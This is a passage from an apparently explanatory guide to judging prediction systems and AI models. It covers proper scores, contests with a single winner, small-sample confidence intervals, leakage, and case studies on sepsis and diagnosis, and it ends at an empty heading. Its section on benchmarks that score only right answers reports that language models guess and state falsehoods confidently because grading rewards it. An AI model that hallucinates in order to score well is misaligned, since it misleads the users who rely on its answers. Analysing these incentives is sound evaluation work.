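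Forecasters can face severe consequences. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. The trial concerned one earthquake, and such cases put no similar pressure on people who raise false alarms.

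Evaluators can avoid the problem by grouping cases by what the forecaster said. For example, they can check how often an earthquake followed a stated risk of 1%, because the forecaster fixed that group before the outcomes were known. For probability forecasts, Lerch and colleagues also recommend proper scores that give more weight to extreme values while still counting false alarms.

#### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

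The same choice can decide whether AI or conventional weather models score better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather centre ECMWF, on record-breaking weather over land in 2022. When scored only where records occurred, HRES generally had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind. On a score that also counts false alarms, all three AI models beat HRES at longer lead times.

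The results for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, show why.

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were wrong | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly forecasts more records partly because it forecasts so many. The AI models forecast too few, as one would expect from training to minimise average error. That training favours forecasts of the average outcome, which are rarely extreme.

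The second score isn't neutral either. It penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss when both are the same distance from the record, and it favours models trained on squared error. Biegert and colleagues then applied a version of Murphy's decomposition and found that most of the difference between the models came from calibration. Their discrimination was similar, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat behind. Someone who fears an unannounced heatwave more than a needless warning could reasonably prefer HRES. But the error on observed records isn't enough to justify that choice, because a model that exaggerated everything would also do well on that measure.

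### Contests with one winner

Evaluators who score every case with a strictly proper rule can still reward forecasters for misreporting their estimates if only the top scorer wins. Reporting the true estimate maximizes a forecaster's expected score under such a rule, but it may not maximize the chance of finishing first.

Suppose ten people enter a contest with 20 questions about events that will all happen if a particular candidate wins an election and won't happen otherwise. That candidate has a 50% chance of winning. Nine entrants honestly answer 50% to every question, so they will each get a Brier score of 0.25. The tenth answers 90% to every question, which scores 0.01 if the candidate wins and 0.81 otherwise. The tenth entrant's expected score is 0.41, much worse than the others', but their chance of winning the contest is 50%, compared with 10% if all ten had answered honestly and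 tied.

Forecasting contests can give entrants an incentive to report something other than their true estimates. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted trying to "structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible. They also cite work showing that this incentive exists even when the questions are unrelated, since an entrant can gain by disagreeing with the crowd.

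Leaderboards of AI forecasters can have the same effect even if no developer intends to gamble. If developers submit many models with different biases, the winner may be one whose bias happened to match the year's events. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models benefit from this, because their forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. They recommend testing over several separate periods that don't depend on the same major event. In the example above, the gambler's chance of beating the honest entrants falls from 50% over one election to 19% on the average score over five independent ones. Paying all entrants according to their scores, rather than only the winner, would also remove most of the incentive to gamble.

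### Tests that count only right answers

Most tests of language models' knowledge give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such grading helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They compare two models with the same knowledge, one that says when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher, so developers who select models by score will tend to select models that guess. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

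Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), finds that only one of ten influential benchmarks gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. It also reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. The last three rows below can be calculated from the first three.

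| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong, in points | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 57% | 79% |
| Share of questions not answered correctly to which it gave a wrong answer | 25% | 97% |

o4-mini answers a higher percentage of questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would give GPT-5-mini the higher score.

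A penalty also determines when a guess raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and the model has a chance *c* of being right, a guess scores *c* − (1 − *c*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *c* exceeds *L* / (1 + *L*). With a penalty of one point, guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence, and penalties of three and nine points raise the threshold to 75% and 90%.

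Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adapt to it. When they told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to guess whenever unsure, the models got 21.8% and 20.2% right, respectively. The original ranking therefore reflected willingness to guess rather than knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and gave no answer if the two responses disagreed. When the questions stated no penalty, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's percentage correct from 71% to 61% but raised its right answers minus its wrong ones from 43 to 52 points. A developer looking only at percentage correct would have rejected the improvement. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative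 scores at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely say how harmful a mistake would be, so good results under a stated penalty may not carry over to normal use.

#### The "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on its own set of difficult factual questions. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

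A rate of 60% means that when the model fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one 60% of the time instead of a partial answer or a refusal. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that got 90 questions out of 100 right, got 6 wrong and declined 4 would have a rate of 60%, although only 6% of its answers would be wrong. A model that got 20 right, got 8 wrong and declined 72 would have a rate of 10%, but 29% of its answers would be wrong.

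The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it will still give 10 wrong answers, but its rate will rise to 50%. A model can also get a rate of zero by never answering.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores refusals as zero. This discourages blind guessing, but answering still raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%, as Kalai and colleagues point out about scores that subtract one point per error. That threshold may be acceptable when errors do little harm, but not for a question such as the weight limit of a lift. A buyer with a different tolerance for errors can recalculate the score from the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers. Those numbers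 can't be worked out from the index or the hallucination rate alone.

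## How little a small test can show

Every figure in the previous sections comes from a limited number of cases, and a new sample would have given a somewhat different one. Suppose a vendor tests the invented system on 500 new cases. At a base rate of 1%, about five will be events. If the system flags four of those five, its measured sensitivity is 80%. But tossing a coin for each event would also flag at least four of the five 19% of the time.

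A *confidence interval* gives a range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. Analysts calculate a 95% interval with a method that, over many repetitions of the test on fresh cases, would produce intervals containing the true value about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, a good choice for percentages, includes every possible true value *θ* that satisfies:

|measured share − *θ*| ≤ 1.96 × √[*θ*(1 − *θ*) / *n*]

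The square root is the typical distance between the measured share and *θ* in a test with *n* cases. If a system catches four events out of five, the interval runs from 38% to 96%, so the system might miss most events or almost none.

### Events matter more than cases

The *n* in the formula is the denominator of the share being estimated. For sensitivity, *n* is the number of events, regardless of how many other cases the test contains.

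| Events flagged | Cases needed at a 1% base rate | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 5 | 500 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 2,000 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 10,000 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 40,000 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many events. But percentage correct has a narrow interval even in the smallest test, because it counts all 500 cases. If the system flags 4 of the 5 events and leaves 470 of the 495 non-events unflagged, it is right in 94.8% of cases, with an interval from 92% to 96%. A vendor could publish that interval while knowing very little about what share of events the system misses.

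The AUC has the same weakness, because every pair it compares includes an event. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, a common approximation, an AUC of 0.85 from 10 events among 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about 0.15. Adding 19,000 non-events leaves the margin at 0.15, but with 200 events among 20,000 cases, it falls to about 0.03.

### When a test finds no errors

A system that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

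A pilot of AI prescribing in Utah illustrates the rule. In October 2026 Nolla Health began using an AI system to prescribe acne creams and other topical treatments to adults. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then issues prescriptions itself for up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. From then on, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

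The figures below are arithmetic about imaginary clean records, not results from the pilot.

| Patients reviewed without an error | Error rate that is still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 500 | about 0.6% |
| 600 | about 0.5% |

The last row is based on the second stage, which the company's medical adviser describes in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* as the next 500 or so patients, bringing the total to about 600. With an error rate of 0.6%, the system would make 600 errors if it treated 100,000 people.

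Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets before it can move to the next stage. The targets include 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. A hundred patients are enough for a rough check of agreement. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would reach 95 out of 100 only about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fall short about 21% of the time. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's statement that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the launch.

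The target for serious adverse events is much weaker. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 200, there would still be a 61% chance of no such harm among the first 100. Those patients also receive only prescriptions that two doctors have approved, so a lack of harm reflects the doctors' judgement as well as the system's. The prescriptions that doctors reject at this stage are better evidence about the system. The company's adviser told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases, which is enough to reveal fairly rare errors. The state would need to know how many of the system's recommendations in those cases could have caused serious harm, which an overall agreement rate does not show.

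In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic recommends prescription renewals. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which does not give the number of cases. The 95% confidence interval would run from 84% to 95% with 100 cases, and from 89% to 93% with 1,000. An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions no reported serious safety incidents but says it is too soon for firm conclusions. Without the number of renewals, readers can't use the rule of three to estimate how high the rate of such incidents could be.

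### How many events are enough

For years, the usual advice for testing a medical model on new patients was to include at least 100 events. This advice comes partly from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015). Collins and colleagues tested six published models on samples of different sizes, drawn repeatedly from a large dataset, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

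*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a starting point and recommends calculating the number of patients needed for each model. Researchers state the base rate, AUC and spread of probabilities they expect, usually based on the study that developed the model. They then decide how narrow the interval for each performance measure should be, calculate how many patients each measure requires, and use the largest number.

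In *n* cases with a base rate of *b*, a calibrated model predicts *nb* events. The actual number varies by chance with a standard deviation of √[*nb*(1 − *b*)], so the observed-to-expected ratio has a standard deviation of √[(1 − *b*) / *nb*]. For a 95% margin of error of 10% either way, 1.96 times the ratio's standard deviation must equal 0.1, so the test needs about 384 × (1 − *b*) events.

*P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of risk prediction in ovarian cancer surgery, uses Riley's method to plan tests of a future model with an AUC of 0.7. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

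| Outcome | Base rate | Patients needed | Events among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any complication | 50% | 416 | 208 |
| Serious complication | 20% | 1,538 | 308 |
| Death | 2% | 18,839 | 377 |

The test for deaths needs 45 times as many patients as the test for any complication, but less than twice as many events.

Different measures also need different numbers of events. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They expect 43% of the patients to deteriorate and the model to have an AUC of 0.77.

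| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients | Events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold (standardised) | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

The test therefore needs 949 patients. Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 tests of this model with only 100 patients each, assuming that its probabilities were exactly right. The estimated frequency of deterioration still ranged from 0% to about 30% for predicted risks below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% for a predicted risk of 90%. A hospital that ran one such test could easily reject a perfectly calibrated model. With 949 patients, the estimates varied by only about 5 to 15 percentage points for most predicted risks.

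Riley and colleagues are right that no single minimum suits every model. If the patients' risks are more alike than in the covid-19 example, 949 patients are too few to estimate the slope as precisely. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) also found calculations based on simulations more reliable than rules of thumb. The old minimum is still useful for spotting inadequate tests, since a claim based on a dozen events falls far short of it. ADNEX's test, with 434 malignant tumours, easily exceeds that minimum, and the interval for its sensitivity of 95% runs from 93% to 97%.

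### Error bars for small language-model tests

Tests of language models can also be very small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point to one benchmark with 75 machine-learning competitions and another with 15 mathematics problems. When developers report error bars for such tests, they usually calculate them with this formula:

measured share ± 1.96 × √[measured share × (1 − measured share) / *n*]

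This formula looks like the Wilson formula but uses the measured share in place of the possible true values. For four right answers out of five, it gives an interval from 45% to 115%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100% with no margin of error, which would mean the model is never wrong. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 questions, so they knew each model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. *Bootstrapping*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then update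 on the results.

The shortfall at 100 questions is modest, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula works for tests with thousands of independent questions. But they see no fixed number of questions at which it becomes safe, and the alternatives take only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to use the usual formula for a small test.

### Repeated cases and tuned thresholds

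All these formulas assume the cases are independent. If a test includes several scans of each patient, a system that misses a tumour on one scan is likely to miss it on the next. With *m* scans per patient and a correlation of *r* between results for the same patient, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as the formula assumes. Suppose a test has ten scans of each of 100 patients with tumours, and the correlation is 0.5. The variance is then 5.5 times as large, so the 1,000 scans provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. A sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of 5.8 percentage points rather than the 2.5 that the formula gives.

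Results are not independent when several questions in a language-model test are about the same passage, or when many questions in a forecasting test depend on the same election. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends correcting confidence intervals for how closely results within a group agree. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the corrected intervals were still too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping was reliable at every test size they tried.

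Choosing a threshold on the test data makes the performance figures too high. The breast-screening threshold described earlier, for example, was the lowest score of any cancer in the test. If new cancers resemble the old ones, a new cancer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking among the old scores. With *n* cancers in the test, the chance that a new one falls below the threshold is therefore 1 / (*n* + 1). A threshold set on ten cancers would miss about 9% of new ones on average, and one set on 100 would miss about 1%. Developers can avoid this bias by fixing the threshold on one set of cases and reporting results on another.

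### The best of 20 equal systems

Reporting only the best result from many systems also inflates accuracy. Suppose a company builds 20 systems that each catch 80% of events in the long run, and tests each one on a separate set of 100 events. The number caught will typically differ from 80 by about four. On average, the highest scorer of the 20 will catch 87, although it is no better than the rest.

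A confidence interval for the winner's score does not correct for choosing the best of 20 systems. If the winner catches 88 or more events, which happens 40% of the time, its 95% Wilson interval lies entirely above its true sensitivity of 80%. The company can get an unbiased figure by testing the winner again on new cases, where it will catch 80% of events on average. If all 20 systems are tested on the same events, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the winner's score will be less inflated on average.

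Published research can contain the same bias. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues reviewed 40 models from 38 studies in *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025). When a study compared several models, they included the one that performed best. The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but only three studies tested a model on data from elsewhere or from another period. Some of the high AUCs are therefore probably due to luck.

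Significance tests have a similar problem, known as *multiple comparisons*. If a company compares 20 systems with an equally good rival, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so that each one has only a 0.25% chance of a false finding.

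Subgroup results involve many comparisons, each based on few events. Suppose a system catches 80% of events in each of ten age groups, and the test includes ten events from each group. There is a 68% chance that it will catch every event in at least one group, and a 28% chance that it will miss at least half the events in at least one group. A real weakness can also go unnoticed. If the system caught only 50% of events in one group, it would still have a 17% chance of catching at least seven out of ten.

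Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared 12 language models on several hundred questions about world events. Lu reports Brier scores by topic but warns that arts and recreation (16 questions) and sports (32 questions) have too few questions for meaningful comparisons.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose an old system catches 16 of 20 events and its replacement catches 12 of another 20. The difference is 20 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 8 points in the new system's favour to 48 points against it. Because the interval includes zero, the vendor can truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the new system may be far worse. The smaller the test, the easier it is to get this result.

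To show that two systems are about equally good, researchers use an *equivalence test*. Before seeing the results, they choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice, such as five percentage points. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference and conclude that the systems are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points. The method uses a 90% interval because it combines two tests, one in each direction, each with a 5% chance of error. A small sample makes equivalence harder to show because it widens the interval.

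Suppose two systems each have a true sensitivity of 80% and are tested on separate sets of cases. For an 80% chance of passing a test that their sensitivities are within five percentage points of each other, each system needs about 1,100 events, or about 110,000 cases at a base rate of 1%. A buyer who only wants to know that the new system is not more than five points worse can use a one-sided version, called a *non-inferiority test*, which needs about 800 events per system.

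Testing both systems on the same cases can reduce these margins of error, because differences in case difficulty cancel out. Suppose one system catches 80 of 100 events and another catches 75. The margin on the five-point difference would be about 12 points if they were tested on different events, but about five if they were tested on the same events and their results differed on only seven. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend paired comparisons for language models, but with Bayesian intervals when the test is small.

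In Lu's results, the models o3 and o3-pro had Brier scores of 0.135 and 0.139, each with a standard error of about 0.01. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 0.024 in o3-pro's favour to 0.031 in o3's favour. The data therefore don't show which model is better. They also don't show that the models are equivalent to within 0.01, which would take about five times as many questions even if the measured scores were identical. A paired analysis would probably need fewer, because both models answered the same questions.

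## Whether the test resembles the use

A confidence interval accounts for chance differences between samples of cases from the same source. It doesn't account for the possibility that the cases in actual use may differ from those in the test, or that some information available in the test may be missing later. A test on a million cases can therefore give a very precise accuracy figure that is still far from the accuracy the buyer will get.

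### Leakage

*Leakage* is information in the test that the system will not have in real use. Suppose developers have 10,000 cases, including 100 events, and balance the data by copying each event until it appears 99 times. They then set aside a random fifth of the records for testing. Nearly every event in the test now has about 80 copies in the training data. A system that had only memorised the training data would score a sensitivity close to 100%, even if it could not detect any new events. Splitting the data before copying avoids this.

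Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort such errors into eight types, which fall into three groups:

- Developers fail to keep the training and test data apart, as in the example above.
- The system uses a predictor that gives the answer away. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it.
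- The test cases differ from the cases that the claim is about. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

In its latest count, from May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 648 papers affected by leakage across 30 fields, up from 294 papers across 17 fields in 2023. The total comes from 41 papers that looked for such errors, so it doesn't measure how common leakage is in research generally. The share of papers with errors varied widely, from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to 17 of 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they probably missed some errors.

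Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed research on predicting civil wars. They found 124 papers and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex methods, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Only those four papers contained errors.

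Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four papers that used complex models to predict war. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which can leak information about the test cases into training. Two others wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in. The fourth used predictors that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but it raised those of the complex models more. The logistic models were not strong baselines, because political scientists had designed them to explain past wars rather than to predict new ones.

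Twelve papers from one field can't show that complex models never help. But all four faulty papers had appeared in leading journals, and nobody could have found the errors by reading them. A buyer who sees only a vendor's report is in the same position as those journals' readers. (A language model tested on past events may already have read how they turned out, a form of leakage that the next section takes up.)

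### The Epic Sepsis Model

Even without such errors, the results of a test may apply only to the place where the developers collected their data. The usual check is *external validation*, which means testing the system on cases from a place, time or population that the developers did not use.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software keeps patient records for more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were using the model, researchers at the university published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital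 stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

The hospital's threshold was a score of 6. Its results follow from the study's totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alarm for 18% of patients but caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, compared with 6.6% if the alarms had been random. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases that doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics. Staff who checked each flagged patient once would check about eight patients to find one case of sepsis. If they responded to every alarm, they would check 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within the next four hours, Healthcare Innovation reported.

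The new hospital was only one reason for the lower AUC. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and left out scores that came too late. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not consider its analysis wrong.

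The model's performance also varies by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for this version range from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

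#### When doctors already suspect the answer

The model's predictors included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises, and two hours later the patient meets the official criteria for sepsis. The test would count the higher score as two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the same model three times, each time counting only predictions made before an earlier cut-off.

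| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Alarms in the last row are right about as often as random alarms. The signs of treatment were antibiotics, fluids and two tests that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these signs came before the patient met the criteria, so an evaluation that ignores them mostly credits the model with detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, made a similar point in a news release. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the model in different ways and reported benefits for patients.

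An early score also uses a shorter record, which could explain part of the fall but is unlikely to explain most of it, because Epic's second version, released in 2022, loses very little under a similar restriction.

#### The second version

Each hospital trains the second version of the sepsis model on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted just the predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The second version beat the first at every site.

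The system still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct. The score needed to catch that share was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases.

The 60% figure also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches 42% of all sepsis cases.

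Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. They compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis across 198,494 visits.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC, all visits | AUC, patients admitted from the emergency department |
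| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The AUC varies by 0.09 with the definition alone, although the scores are the same. It varies even more with the choice of patients. About two-thirds of the visits were to emergency departments and ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and including patients who are this easy to rule out raises the AUC. The last column is the relevant one for a doctor deciding which admitted patients to watch.

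Restricting the test to predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference here either. Restricting it to predictions made before doctors first measured lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients, made more difference, with an AUC of 0.75 for Sepsis-3. Doctors' suspicion may therefore still account for some of the second version's success, but far less than it did for the first.

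### Hard cases and simulated patients

In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's evaluation of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents as they question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. 박 (2026) reports the main results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24.

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
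| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical cases from US emergency departments | 80% | 47% |

*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. That ratio applies to hard cases and doctors who had reference materials. It is almost four to one when the doctors had no reference materials, and 1.7 to one for the emergency cases. Sampling error is a smaller concern than these differences in test conditions, since the 95% interval for an accuracy of 83% on 304 cases runs from 78% to 87%.

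Journals choose unusual, instructive cases that end with a known diagnosis. The 83% therefore resembles a sensitivity for difficult diseases. It doesn't measure how often the system would flag such a disease in someone who doesn't have it. When a disease is rare, even a small rate of these errors would mean that most of the people the system flagged didn't have the disease.

The physicians were generalists, but hospitals normally refer cases this difficult to specialists or a team. The 47-point gap therefore does not measure how MAI-DxO compares with the care those patients would receive, though it is more relevant to places without specialists. The system still led by 33 points on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary practice, so its advantage does not depend entirely on obscure diseases.

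In a simulation, researchers can give doctors and AI systems identical cases and see whether they ask useful questions and interpret the answers correctly, without putting any patient at risk. But the answers come from a written record. Real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, and if a system orders a test that the original patient never had, the simulation has to refuse or make up a result. A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't establish that a patient would have recovered sooner. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the benchmark study did not measure patient outcomes.

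Another *Science* study, from April 2026, came somewhat closer to practice. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. Such records contain the gaps and distractions that a published case leaves out. However, doctors had already treated these patients, so the model worked from the questions and tests those doctors had chosen.

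Microsoft has now arranged a study with real patients, also at Beth Israel Deaconess. This will address most of the weaknesses of simulation, but it won't show whether the results hold elsewhere. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the emergency cases in the *Science* study came from the MIMIC-IV-ED dataset. That dataset consists of records from the same hospital.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

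Developers often can't observe the event they care about, so they use a substitute, or *proxy*, such as the arrests that stood in for crimes in the section on calibration. Testing the system at another site wouldn't reveal the error this causes if that site also recorded arrests in place of crimes.

Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known medical case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). US health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those given extra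 care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs reasonably well, so testing it against costs would not have revealed the disparity.

Another problem, which researchers call *selective labels*, arises when someone's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same risk score. Judges release the 200 who seem safest, for reasons that are not in the data, and 40 of them reoffend. If the judges had also released the other 800, another 400 would have reoffended, so the true risk at this score is 440 in 1,000, or 44%. But the records cover only the released defendants, so a system that states a risk of 20% looks perfectly calibrated. If a court trusted that system and released all 1,000, it would expect 200 to reoffend, but 440 would.

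Sepsis data have the same weakness. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having an infection only if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics. Wong and colleagues concede that their test therefore does not count patients whose sepsis went untreated as sepsis cases. The test records a correct negative when the model also misses such a patient, and a false alarm when the model raises an alarm that doctors ignore, even though a hospital would want that warning.

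### Changes over time

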